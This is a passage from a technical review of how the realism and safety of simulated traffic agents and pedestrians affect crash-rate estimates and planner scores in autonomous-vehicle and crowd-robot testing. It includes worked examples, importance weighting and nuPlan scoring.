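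Koeberle and colleagues measured the two goals separately. Their agents followed a fixed path through the roundabout and controlled only their speed. One policy learned by reinforcement alone, using the standard algorithm PPO. It lost two points for a collision and earned a small bonus for speed, up to 50 km/h. Another learned by adversarial imitation (GAIL), in which a second network learns to tell recorded driving from simulated driving and the policy earns reward when that network mistakes its driving for recorded driving.

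They then built MOPPO, which pursues both rewards at once. Adding the two together is the obvious way to do this, but a change that improves one can undo the other. MOPPO computes a separate training step for each, g_S for safety and g_D for resemblance to the data. If the two point in opposing directions, meaning that their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of each:

$$g_S' = g_S-\frac{g_S\cdot g_D}{\lVert g_D\rVert^2}\,g_D$$

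It does the same to g_D with the roles swapped, then follows the sum. The table gives the average error against the recorded human path at 15 seconds and the share of scenes with a collision. "Mixed" policies were trained on every scene twice, once with replayed traffic and once with IDM traffic.

| Policy | Error at 15 s | Collisions, replayed traffic | Collisions, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
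| IDM | 8.74 m | 24% | 20% |
| Behaviour cloning | 13.16 m | 86% | 82% |
| GAIL | 4.66 m | 40% | 78% |
| PPO | 8.13 m | 17% | 40% |
| PPO, mixed | 6.38 m | 17% | 21% |
| MOPPO | 4.60 m | 28% | 66% |
| MOPPO, mixed | 4.65 m | 10% | 32% |

GAIL stays much closer to the human path than PPO, but PPO crashes less than half as often. In replayed traffic, the mixed version of MOPPO matches GAIL's error and has fewer collisions than PPO, although the difference between 10% and 17% is only about nine of the 128 scenes.

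The new algorithm accounts for only part of the improvement. When MOPPO trained on replayed traffic alone, as GAIL and PPO did, it still collided more often than PPO, 28% to 17%. Training on varied traffic lowered its rate to 10%. The trade-off returns in IDM traffic, where mixed MOPPO collides in 32% of scenes and mixed PPO in 21%.

Adding cautious agents to a scene doesn't make it safe if the agents can't anticipate one another. GAIL's collisions nearly doubled when the surrounding cars could brake. Its frontal collisions fell slightly, from 30% to 27%, so the extra ones came from the side or from behind. Presumably the IDM cars, which detect only what is in a cone ahead of them, drove into an agent that wasn't where the IDM assumes a car will be.

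These results provide little evidence about the effect of removing human crashes. The people in the recordings presumably had almost no collisions, so even the best policy, at 10%, crashed far more than they did, and every collision that training removed brought it closer to them. PPO lost their pace because its reward favoured fast, collision-free driving and gave nothing for moving through a roundabout as people do. Koeberle and colleagues therefore found a trade-off between two ways of falling short of human driving, crashing more often than people do and failing to match their pace.

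### Using the realism score as the reward

A collision penalty always pushes an agent toward fewer collisions, however few there already are. Two recent methods instead reward a trained imitation model, SMART, for scoring higher on the Waymo challenge. In principle, this can correct an agent that crashes too rarely as well as one that crashes too often.

The score belongs to a whole set of runs, so training has to work out which runs earned it. *RLFTSim* does this by leaving each one out in turn. If $\mathcal{M}_{-i}$ is the realism score of the set without run i, the reward for run i is

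$$r_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal{M}_{-j}-\mathcal{M}_{-i}$$

Suppose there are four runs, and the score is 0.78 when any one of the first three is left out and 0.74 when the fourth is left out. The average of these four scores is 0.77, so the fourth run gets +0.03 and the others get −0.01 each. Training then makes behaviour like the fourth run's more likely, and a further term keeps the model from moving too far from where it started.

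*RLFTSim* also tried a plain penalty for collisions and road departures on the same model. The realism score fell from 0.7804 to 0.7786, whereas the leave-one-out reward raised it to 0.7830. Both changes are small but probably real, since the standard errors are about 0.0003. The loss occurred in the score for behaviour relative to the map, which fell from 0.9167 to 0.9117. The score for interactions between road users, which includes collisions, hardly changed (0.8032 before and 0.8037 after), so the lower realism score is not direct evidence that imposed safety reduces fidelity.

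A penalty for leaving the road made the agents' road behaviour look less human, but part of this apparent loss of realism may come from faulty labels. Many of the road departures in Waymo's labels are probably false, and an agent that never leaves the road gets almost no credit on those paths. Training a model on the realism score also rewards it for reproducing any errors in the labels.

*Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) uses a simpler reward to train its model, SMART-R1. The reward is each simulation's score minus a fixed threshold of 0.77, which is roughly the score the model already gets. Training reinforces behaviour that scores above the threshold and discourages behaviour that scores below it. A penalty again keeps the model near its starting point, and rounds of imitation before and after the reward stage keep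 it from forgetting what it learned from human data.

SMART-R1's safety gains over the same model after imitation alone were slight. Its score rose from 0.9702 to 0.9709 for collisions, from 0.9524 to 0.9554 for staying on the road, and from 0.9805 to 0.9817 for obeying red lights. To find out what the reward stage contributed, Pei and colleagues compared training recipes on 2% of the validation scenes. Two rounds of imitation scored 0.7730, and adding the reward stage between them raised the score to 0.7746. They used a small sample to save computing time, and cite earlier work in which it led to the same conclusions as the full set. But if the standard error on the full set is about 0.0003, as in *RLFTSim*, it is about seven times as large on the 2% sample, or 0.002. Testing both recipes on the same scenes cancels some of the noise, but a difference of 0.0016 is still weak evidence that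 the reward stage helped.

### Self-play and the case for imposed safety

Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) give the most direct argument for making simulated agents safe. They argue that a test needs agents that behave as its designer intends. If one scenario in ten contains unintended behaviour, engineers have to review the failures by hand to find which ones are evidence about the tested car. The argument also applies to dangerous agents. An agent meant to force a near-collision is unreliable if it often fails to, just as one meant to drive normally is unreliable if it crashes at random.

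They trained their agents entirely by self-play, without any recorded actions to imitate. The recordings supplied only the maps, the starting positions and the destinations. An agent's reward was

$$r = 1.0\,[\text{goal reached}]-0.75\,[\text{collision}]-0.75\,[\text{off-road}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. One small network controlled up to 64 vehicles per scene, each of which could see 50 metres around it, and training took a day on a single graphics processor. In 10,000 unfamiliar scenarios, the agents reached 99.81% of their goals, with 0.44% colliding and 0.31% leaving the road. The average includes many vehicles that started next to their destinations. Leaving those out, Cornelisse and colleagues give 99.4% of goals, 0.5% collisions and 0.6% road departures.

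That is less than a tenth as many collisions as BehaviorGPT and VBD had, but it still isn't safe by human standards. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that the agents crash about once every 30 minutes of driving. A Michigan driver averaging 25 miles per hour would go about 13,000 hours between reported crashes. About 9% of the test scenarios still contained at least one failure, often because several vehicles had to work out which would go first.

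Montali and colleagues' objection that removing collisions cuts off the tail of the human driving distribution doesn't apply to self-play agents yet, because these agents don't crash for human reasons. They crash far more than people do, at roundabouts and in crowded scenes that the network handles badly, and never from distractions such as looking at a phone. Removing the remaining collisions would make them more useful for nearly any test, but they would still lack the mistakes human drivers make, which someone would have to add on purpose.

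Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that designers could do this by tuning the agents to a chosen collision rate, but they didn't test it. They instead used tuning to teach the agents to reach destinations behind them, which took 15 minutes of extra training on 13 hand-made scenarios. Choosing a collision rate would only be a start, because an agent can crash as often as people do but in places where people wouldn't.

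Self-play loses fidelity mostly in ordinary driving. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their agents resemble real road users, and they left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) criticise self-play training for rewarding an agent when it reaches its goal and then removing it. This gives the agent a reason to accelerate unnaturally, and the scene gets emptier and easier as it goes on. A collision penalty doesn't necessarily produce polite or careful drivers, either. The experiments with 30 minutes of human data showed that agents trained by self-play alone hurry through narrow gaps. They avoid contact, but they might well make a human driver beside them brake or swerve.

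### Keeping self-play close to a human model

SPACeR, the method that Chang and colleagues propose, keeps the collision penalty but ties the agents to a model of human driving. The reference model, CATK, has learned from recordings and gives a probability for every action in every situation. Self-play then uses this reward at each step t:

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

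The task reward covers goals, collisions and road departures, as before. The second term is higher when the chosen action a_t is one that the reference model π_ref considers likely in situation s_t. Training adjusts the policy π_θ to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta;A[r])-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

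The first part is the usual PPO objective, which makes actions more likely if they earn more reward than expected (A[r] is that surplus). The second part subtracts a penalty for differing from the reference model over the whole range of possible actions. If p(a) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to action a, and q(a) is the reference model's probability for the same action, the penalty is

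$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{a}p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

This is zero if the two give every action the same probability. The constants α and β set how much each kind of resemblance counts. The reference model receives the entire scene s_t, while each agent receives only its surroundings o_t, so during training the reference model guides the agents using information they don't have.

On the Waymo metric, self-play with the task reward alone scored 0.710 and SPACeR scored 0.741. Chang and colleagues also trained two imitation models for comparison: SMART, which scored 0.720, and CATK, which scored 0.766. SMART had a collision rate of 17% and CATK 6%, and SPACeR had fewer collisions and fewer road departures than either. SPACeR is also about 50 times smaller than CATK and simulates about nine times as many scenes per second. It is safer than CATK, its reference model, but a little less realistic.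 The metric may exaggerate this loss of realism. In one case, the recorded driver turned into a car park and the SPACeR agent drove straight on, which was legal, but the agent got a low map score because it didn't do what the human did.

Nearly all the benefit comes from the β term. With a goal reward and the α term alone, realism was 0.69, slightly worse than with no human signal. With the β term instead, it was 0.73, and it rose to 0.74 when Chang and colleagues dropped the goal reward and kept only the penalties for collisions and road departures. The α term rewards likely actions, which pushes an agent towards the single most likely one, whereas the β term matches the whole distribution and so preserves some of the variety among human drivers.

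How much of that variety survives a collision penalty can be worked out for a single decision. Set α to zero, and let r(a) be the reward to expect from action a. The policy that maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence is

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}$$

In the earlier example, one in ten oncoming drivers brakes late, and half of those crash. With a reward of −0.75 for a crash, late braking has an expected reward of −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375, and prompt braking has zero. The trained agents brake late 7% of the time with β = 1, but only 0.26% of the time, or about once in 380 encounters, with β = 0.1. Such agents could still look very human in ordinary traffic, because the penalty acts only on behaviour that leads to crashes. A developer who wants to keep human mistakes therefore has to choose β with those mistakes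 in mind. An overall realism score is almost no help in this choice, because rare mistakes barely affect it.

The calculation also assumes that the reference model brakes late as often as people do. CATK was trained on Waymo's recordings, which contain very few serious driving mistakes. Even a large β would therefore keep the agents close to a model trained on few such mistakes.

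## Why safer simulated agents can hide a tested system's faults

A car that pulls out too early will crash only if the oncoming driver also fails to brake in time. Simulated agents that are safer than people affect both parts of this. They make fewer errors for the tested car to deal with, and they recover from more of the errors that the tested car makes. The argument that this hides faults goes as follows:

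1. A crash between road users needs an error by one of them and a failure by the others to recover from it.
2. Careful agents err less often than people, so the tested car rarely has to recover from anyone else's mistake.
3. Careful agents also recover more often than people do, so fewer of the tested car's own errors end in a crash.
4. A test that counts crashes will therefore report too few, and the missing ones include crashes that the tested car would have caused or failed to avoid on a real road.

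Reconstructions of real fatal crashes show how much a driver's response to another driver's error matters. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes simulations in which Waymo's software replaced first the driver who started the conflict, then the driver who had to respond. In the first role, it avoided the crash in all 52 simulations because it didn't make the original error. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) kept the original error and changed only the response. Across 16 conflicts, Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, reduced it by 84%.

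A simulated agent could therefore prevent most of the harm from an error that killed someone on a real road, just by always paying attention. The 84% doesn't measure how often ordinary drivers make up for one another's errors, since the real driver had failed to do so in every case. The errors were also human, and a self-driving car's errors may be easier or harder to recover from.

### A worked example

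The numbers in this example are invented. Let e_T be the chance that the tested car errs in an encounter with another driver, and f_A the chance that the other driver then fails to rescue it. Let e_A be the chance that the other driver errs, and f_T the chance that the tested car fails to absorb that error. Encounters in which both err are rare enough to ignore, so the crash rate per encounter is

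$$R = e_T f_A + e_A f_T$$

| | Human traffic | Careful agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tested car errs | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Other driver fails to rescue it | 10% | 1% |
| Other driver errs | 1 in 5,000 | never |
| Tested car fails to absorb the error | 5% | 5%, but the case never arises |
| Crashes per encounter | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

In human traffic, the tested car's errors and other drivers' errors each cause one crash per 100,000 encounters, for a total of two. With careful agents, which never err and rescue the tested car from 99% of its errors, the measured rate is 0.1 per 100,000, a twentieth of the true rate. It falls this far only when both changes are made. If the agents never erred but rescued the tested car only as often as people do, the measured rate would be 1 per 100,000. If they erred like people but rescued it 99% of the time, the rate would be 1.1 per 100,000.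 Both figures are about half the true rate because one source of crashes remains in each case.

In a million encounters, the tested car makes about 100 errors in either kind of traffic. In human traffic, the engineers would see about 20 crashes. With careful agents, they would expect one crash and have a 37% chance of seeing none.

The test also hides one kind of fault more than the other. Suppose an update doubles the tested car's own errors. The true crash rate rises from 2 to 3 in 100,000, and the test result doubles, so an engineer who compares the two versions might notice. Now suppose the update instead raises the share of other drivers' errors that the car fails to absorb from 5% to 50%. The true rate rises to 11 in 100,000, but the test result doesn't change.

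Removing a simulated agent's errors lowers the measured crash rate without hiding a fault if no tested car could have avoided the resulting crashes. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports collisions in which a simulated car hit the car driven by the paper's learned planner from behind, or cut in with too small a gap. The paper calls these crashes largely unavoidable for the tested car. But it adds that its planner works from a single snapshot of the scene, and that a planner with some memory of the preceding moments might have avoided some of the crashes. If so, those crashes were at least partly due to a weakness in the tested planner, which safer simulated cars would have hidden.

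### Correcting the result by weighting

If the agents err at the wrong rate, a tester can sometimes correct for it afterwards. Let x stand for everything that the surrounding drivers do in a run. People do x with probability p(x), and the simulated agents do it with probability q(x). Let f(x) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate in human traffic is then

$$\mu=\sum_x f(x)\,p(x)=\sum_x f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)$$

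The right-hand side is an average over runs with the simulated agents, in which each crash counts p(x)/q(x) times. So the tester simulates n runs, x₁ to xₙ, and computes

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

This method, called importance weighting, gives an estimate that is right on average provided that q(x) is above zero wherever f(x)p(x) is (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*). In a simulated driving test, every behaviour by which people contribute to a crash must therefore have some chance of occurring.

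Return to the example, and to the crashes that begin with another driver's error. Suppose the agents make such errors in 1 of 500,000 encounters, a hundred times too rarely. These crashes then turn up once in 10 million runs, each counts as 100, and the average comes to the correct 1 in 100,000. But it takes a long time to get there. If crashes of this kind turn up at a rate ε in the test, the relative error of the estimate is about

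$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\varepsilon}}$$

An error of 10% therefore takes about 100/ε runs, enough to see about a hundred crashes.

| How often the agents err | What each crash counts | Runs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 (the human rate) | 1 | 10 million |
| 1 in 500,000 | 100 | 1 billion |
| Never | – | No number is enough |

As in the Mcity risk estimate, a test needs fewer runs if its agents err too often and more if they err too rarely. In the second case, a tester who stops early may not realise that anything is missing. After a million runs with the agents that err once in 500,000 encounters, there is a 90% chance that no crash of this kind has occurred, which would make the estimate for such crashes zero. Even when some do occur, a few runs can dominate the result. In one of Owen's examples, which estimates the chance that a software project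 badly overruns, a poor choice of the sampling distribution q makes 10,000 samples about as informative as five, with 43% of the weight on a single sample.

If the simulated agents never err, there are no runs with agent errors for the tester to weight. Even if the tester corrects for the agents' extra rescues, the estimate settles at 1 in 100,000, half the true rate. Further runs narrow the margin of error but don't bring the estimate closer to the true rate.

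This gives developers a reason to prefer some forms of imposed safety to others. They can correct for the self-play agents in the earlier calculation, which braked late once in 380 encounters instead of once in ten, by counting each late braking about 38 times. They can't make this correction for a filter that forbids dangerous moves, or for the plain IDM formula, which always gives the same response to the same situation. Pruning the runs that collide is worse, because it gives every crash a probability of zero.

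Even where correction is possible, the tester has to know p, the rate at which people make each error. Long runs are also harder to correct because the weights for successive actions multiply. If an agent chooses ten times a second for eight seconds, and people are 10% likelier than the agent to make each choice, the run gets a weight of 1.1⁸⁰, or about 2,000. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calculates the weights one step at a time and sets a minimum for the probabilities used in the test, which limits the size of each weight. In a small grid world where the chance of failure was about 4 in 1,000, this method needed 552 episodes to reach a stable estimate, compared with 19,306 for ordinary sampling.

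In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) give an example of poor coverage. They tested a car in overtaking manoeuvres and used a stand-in model of that car to work out which situations were dangerous enough to simulate often. When the stand-in was more conservative than the tested car, the weighted estimate never reached the true crash rate, probably because the test left out situations that only the tested car would mishandle. Adding stand-ins with normal and aggressive driving styles solved the problem. The excess caution was in the model of the tested car rather than in the other drivers, but it had the same effect of leaving out crashes that the weights could not restore.

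### The same car in two kinds of traffic

*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tested one driving model in two versions of a three-lane highway. The tested car followed the IDM formula and a rule for changing lanes. In the first version, the simulator SUMO ran the surrounding traffic, also using IDM, with one of SUMO's own lane-changing rules. In the second, each surrounding car chose its moves at random, with probabilities taken from what people had done at similar speeds and distances. Both versions drew on the same large collection of driving data from the University of Michigan, of which the researchers used about 8,200 hours.

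When the simulation used probabilities copied from the data, small inaccuracies built up until the simulated speeds no longer matched the real ones. Yan and colleagues therefore worked out which speeds the traffic would settle into over a long run, then changed the probabilities as little as possible to make those speeds match.

The tested car drove 5 million tests of 400 metres in each version of the traffic, or about 1.2 million miles per version. It had no accidents in the SUMO traffic and 276 in the traffic fitted to human data, or 5.5 per 100,000 tests. Having no accidents in 5 million tests implies, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 0.06 per 100,000. The choice of traffic therefore changed the measured rate by a factor of at least 90.

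Yan and colleagues attribute the clean record to SUMO, which they describe as "designed for accident-free simulations". They also measured how far each kind of traffic was from the data, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For the gaps between cars, SUMO's IDM traffic scored 0.66 and the fitted traffic 0.20. The IDM cars kept to a much narrower range of speeds and gaps than human drivers did.

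Traffic can therefore be too easy even if nobody in it makes what we would call an error. If a simulated car varies its speed less than a human driver would, the tested car behind it will seldom get very close, and crashes arise from the shortest gaps.

The 276 accidents aren't a good estimate of how often this car would crash on a real highway. They come to about one every 4,500 miles, roughly 75 times the human rate in Michigan's records. The driving model may really be that bad, but Yan and colleagues checked their traffic against real speeds, gaps and lane changes, not against a real crash rate. No car in the fitted traffic could slow below 20 m/s (72 km/h) or brake harder than 4 m/s², which probably turned some close calls into accidents. The total also doesn't separate crashes due to the tested car's faults from crashes it could not have avoided. The comparison is therefore strong evidence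 that standard traffic can hide crashes, but only weak evidence of how many it hides.

### Agents that cause trouble by hesitating

The argument rests on the assumption that careful agents make fewer errors, and whether they do depends on what counts as careful. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that rebuilds recorded traffic in simulation, shows two crashes by a learned driving model called VAD. In one, VAD was too cautious in a left turn and collided with oncoming traffic. In the other, it accelerated too slowly and a car behind ran into it.

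VAD was the tested system in both, but a simulated agent could hesitate the same way, for instance by stopping mid-turn in the tested car's path.

In the worked example, suppose that the careful agents hesitate dangerously in 1 of 2,000 encounters and the tested car fails to cope with 5% of these. The test would then show 2.6 crashes in 100,000 encounters, close to the true 2. It would look well calibrated, although nearly all of its crashes would result from hesitation that people don't show. It would still provide no evidence about how the car copes with the errors that people do make. Whether cautious agents cause more crashes than they prevent has to be measured, and the next section looks at planner scores in changed traffic.

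### Pedestrians who ignore the robot

Researchers who build robots to move through crowds have faced the same problem and often go to the opposite extreme. In their simulations, pedestrians avoid one another but walk as if the robot weren't there, which is called the invisible setting. *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses this setting to prevent the robot from learning an "extremely aggressive policy" that makes everyone else yield. *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs* (2024) does so for much the same reason, to avoid a robot that heads straight for its goal and gets too close to people.

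Their worry is about training, which can change the error rate that the worked example kept fixed. A robot trained among simulated people who always make way gets no signal to stop cutting them off, so such agents can create the fault as well as hide it.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, tested robots in 500 cases with simulated pedestrians who reacted to them and 500 with pedestrians who didn't. One of the robots used ORCA, a collision-avoidance rule that assumes everyone does a share of the avoiding, and so did the pedestrians. The ORCA robot reached its goal in 99% of cases when the pedestrians reacted to it. When they didn't, it reached its goal in 43% and hit someone in the other 57%. This robot also had an extra 10 centimetres of clearance in the tests where pedestrians reacted, but such a small margin seems unlikely to explain most of the difference.

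The invisible setting makes the test too hard. In the notation of the worked example it sets f_A to 100%, so every error by the tested system ends in a crash, ten times as many as among people who fail to rescue it 10% of the time. This is a more useful mistake than the opposite one, because weighting can correct it. Owen's condition requires coverage only of behaviour that leads to harm. Pedestrians who never react include all those who would have failed to react in reality, so the tester can count each crash as 0.1 and recover the right figure. Pedestrians who always step aside leave those cases out. (The correction still misses people who react too late or step the wrong way, since nobody in the invisible setting does either.)

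Some recent tests still use simulated pedestrians that don't respond to the robot. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, Li and Garcke (2026) send a robot through 20 such pedestrians in a space of 12 by 12 metres. They write that the robot "cannot exploit cooperative human responses" because there are none, and concede that this doesn't fully capture how people and robots interact. Real pedestrians do make room, and a robot that never allows for this may classify every path through a dense crowd as unsafe and stop moving, a failure known as the freezing robot problem.

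Li and Garcke also found that robots could avoid the difficult encounters by leaving the test area, which has no walls in the usual version of the benchmark, and going around the crowd. Robots left the area in 16% to 32% of successful runs, depending on the method. When Li and Garcke added walls and counted touching them as a collision, the success rate of CrowdNav++, an established method, fell from 87.0% to about 74.5%, even after retraining.

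### Looking for near misses

Testers can measure close calls as well as crashes, including those in which an agent prevents a collision with the tested car at the last moment. *RECAST* (2026), which presents a method for rendering the vehicles in a driving simulation, reports the share of runs without a collision and the shortest time-to-collision in each run, averaged over the runs. Li and Garcke record how often the robot enters people's personal space.

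Such measures work if the other driver reacts late. In the first left-turn example, the oncoming driver reacted after one second and braked at 4 m/s². When the tested car cleared the lane, the oncoming car was three metres away and still doing 3 m/s, so it was about one second from a collision. A test that flags anything below, say, 1.5 seconds would catch the bad turn. An agent that brakes equally hard but without the one-second delay would stop 17 metres short and never be less than 2.9 seconds from a collision, so the test would flag nothing, although the tested car made the same turn. Measuring how hard the other driver had to brake would catch the bad turn in both cases.

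In tests by Chen and colleagues, near misses gave some warning of one robot's collisions with pedestrians who ignored it, but no warning of another's. The researchers measured how much of the time each robot spent within 20 centimetres of a pedestrian when the pedestrians could react. CADRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning but considers only one pedestrian at a time, spent 10% of its time that close, the most of the five methods. It collided in only 3% of cases in that setting, but in 22% when the pedestrians ignored it. ORCA spent no time that close to anyone, partly because of its extra clearance, yet it had by far the most collisions when the pedestrians ignored it.

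Near misses also can't reveal how the tested system handles errors that the agents never make. If no simulated driver ever drifts out of its lane, the tested car has no chance to respond badly, so there is no crash or near miss to record.

### Comparing two systems

Developers often want to know only which of two systems is safer, and an error that affects both equally would not change the answer. In the worked example, testing with careful agents correctly ranks two versions of a car that differ only in how often they make mistakes of their own, though it exaggerates the difference between them.

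Testing with careful agents can rank two cars wrongly if the cars differ in how they handle other people's errors. Suppose that a second car errs half as often as the first, in 1 of 20,000 encounters, but fails to prevent a crash after 20% of other drivers' errors, compared with 5% for the first car. With careful agents, the second car has 0.5 crashes per million encounters and the first has 1. In human traffic, the second has 45 per million and the first has 20, so a developer who relied on the simulation would release the more dangerous car.

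Something like this happened in Chen and colleagues' experiment:

| Robot | Success, pedestrians react | Success, pedestrians ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 99% | 43% |
| CADRL | 94% | 78% |
| LSTM-RL | 98% | 95% |
| SARL | 99% | 100% |
| LM-SARL | 100% | 100% |

The four robots trained by reinforcement learning rank in nearly the same order in both settings. ORCA is level with the second-best robot when the pedestrians react and last when they don't. Other differences between the settings may explain some of this change, since the learned robots were penalized for getting too close to people, and ORCA had its extra clearance, only in the first setting. But ORCA is the only method in the table whose rule assumes that others will help avoid a collision. Comparing systems among polite agents is therefore most likely to mislead when one system depends on their politeness more than the other.

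## What happens to planner scores when the surrounding traffic changes

The highway test by Yan and colleagues counted only accidents. Public benchmarks give each planner a single score that also rewards progress, so gentler traffic can raise one part of the score while lowering another. Researchers have run several comparisons that keep the planner the same and change only the simulated drivers around it. The results are hard to interpret without knowing how each benchmark calculates its score.

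### How nuPlan scores a drive

A run on nuPlan lasts 15 seconds. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, write its closed-loop score as a product of multipliers and a weighted average:

$$\text{score}=\Big(\prod_{m}s_m\Big)\times\frac{5\,s_{\text{time}}+5\,s_{\text{progress}}+4\,s_{\text{speed}}+2\,s_{\text{comfort}}}{16}$$

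Every s lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the result by 100. There are four multipliers:

- An at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist makes the score zero. Hitting one object such as a traffic cone halves it.
- Leaving the drivable area makes it zero.
- Driving more than 6 metres against the traffic makes it zero, and more than 2 metres halves it.
- Covering less than 20% of the distance that the human driver covered makes it zero.

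In the weighted average, s_time is 1 if the tested car always stays at least 0.95 seconds from a collision, and 0 otherwise. The progress term is the distance the car covers along the human's route divided by the distance the human drove, capped at 1. The speed term falls gradually as the car speeds more, and the comfort term is 1 only if acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits.

Suppose the human in the recording covered 50 metres while turning left. A planner that waits for a gap and then covers 30 metres smoothly scores (5 + 3 + 4 + 2)/16, or 0.875. A planner that pulls out early, covers all 50 metres and narrowly avoids a collision loses the time-to-collision term and scores 0.69. A planner that waits almost the whole time and covers 8 metres scores zero, the same as if it had crashed.

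Even good planners lose points for making too little progress. PDM-Hybrid, which combines driving rules with a learned component, scored 98 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions in IDM traffic but only 90 for progress. With the weights above, the lost progress lowered its overall score by about three points and the collisions by about two. Dauner and colleagues explain that the human drivers often broke the speed limit, so a planner that obeys it can hardly travel as far.

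### Which collisions count

nuPlan penalises only the collisions that a good planner should have prevented. The documentation of nuplan-devkit, the benchmark's software, sorts them by what was moving and where the cars touched:

| Collision | At fault? |
|---|---|
| The tested car is standing still | No |
| The tested car hits something that is standing still | Yes |
| The front of the tested car hits a moving road user | Yes |
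| A moving road user hits the tested car from behind | No |
| The sides touch while both are moving | Only if the tested car is not fully inside one lane |

Dauner and colleagues describe the last rule more broadly than the documentation does, as also covering side collisions in intersections. A car that is hit in the side by an oncoming car while turning left is therefore at fault under their description, but not under the documentation's if it was still inside the marked path for its turn.

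These rules ignore who had the right of way. If another car cuts in so late that nobody could have stopped, and the tested car runs into the back of it, the tested car counts as at fault. If the tested car brakes for no reason and the driver behind hits it, the collision doesn't lower its score. Dauner and colleagues defend ignoring some collisions on the grounds that most other road users don't react. They also mention that vehicles sometimes appear right in front of the tested car, because the simulator contains only what the recording car had detected, and no planner can do much about this.

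### Learned drivers in place of IDM

Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, replaced nuPlan's IDM traffic with the imitation model SMART, retrained on nuPlan's recordings. During simulation, SMART processes the current scene every half second and selects the most probable movement. They tested 13 planners and a replay of the human driver on 1,090 mostly ordinary scenes and 280 hard ones.

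With SMART traffic, 12 of the 13 planners scored lower on the ordinary scenes and 11 scored lower on the hard ones. The average loss was about four points in both cases, and the largest was eight. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that testing with IDM traffic overestimates how well planners drive. They attribute this to the passive driving of IDM cars, which leave large gaps and yield early.

One of the exceptions is PDM-Open, which lost two points on the ordinary scenes and gained one on the hard ones. It takes in only its own movement and the centre line of its route, so it can't exploit polite traffic. Another is the planner that drives by the IDM formula, which scored 77 in both kinds of traffic on the ordinary scenes because it made less progress in SMART traffic but had fewer collisions. When IDM drives all the cars, none of them reacts to a car in the next lane until that car is already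 in front.

That blind spot makes IDM traffic harder for planners in some situations. An IDM driver ignores a car that is trying to merge, whereas a SMART driver may make room. In lane-change scenes, 10 of the 13 planners scored higher with SMART traffic. In scenes where the human stood still in a queue, 12 of the 13 scored lower with SMART traffic. IDM drivers can therefore accommodate the tested car too much when it is behind them and yield too little when it is beside them.

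Hagedorn and colleagues also compare types of planner. On the ordinary scenes, imitation planners lost 5.2 points on average and rule-based planners lost 2.0. On the hard scenes, imitation planners lost 2.8 and rule-based planners lost 4.5. From this they infer that imitation planners get worse in simple scenes and rule-based planners in difficult ones. But the comparison includes only two rule-based planners, and their results changed in opposite directions. The IDM planner lost no points on the ordinary scenes and seven on the hard ones, while PDM-Closed lost four on the ordinary scenes and two on the hard ones. The finding about rule-based planners therefore depends entirely on the IDM planner, the simpler of the two.

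They then tested the planners on 30 lane changes, 10 at each of three traffic densities. In the densest traffic, PDM-Closed fell from 62 to 46 when SMART replaced IDM. CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning in IDM traffic, fell from 66 to 29, and two imitation planners fell from 61 to zero. Two other planners with learned components gained 9 and 11 points. With only 10 scenes, a single failure can shift the average by 10 points, so only the largest of these changes mean much.

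### A second learned model with the opposite result

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of change in *nuPlan-R* with another learned model. Their agents use diffusion, which refines random noise step by step into a path. The simulator uses distance, relative speed and heading to pick the cars most relevant to the tested car. The model drives only those cars, and all the others replay the recording.

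The first test ran one planner for eight seconds at a time in each kind of traffic. IDM cars hit one another least often, in 0.17% of cases, compared with 0.40% for cars that replayed their recorded paths. (Most of the 0.40% probably comes from inaccurate outlines, as in Waymo's data.) Yet the tested car collided most often in IDM traffic, in 2.33% of cases, compared with 1.53% in replayed traffic and 1.45% with the learned agents.

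The cause is again what the IDM formula leaves out. At one junction, an IDM car followed the centre of its lane straight into the tested car's path, while a learned agent adjusted its turn to avoid it. IDM cars don't collide much with one another because they mostly follow each other in lanes, but this doesn't protect a tested car that drives differently.

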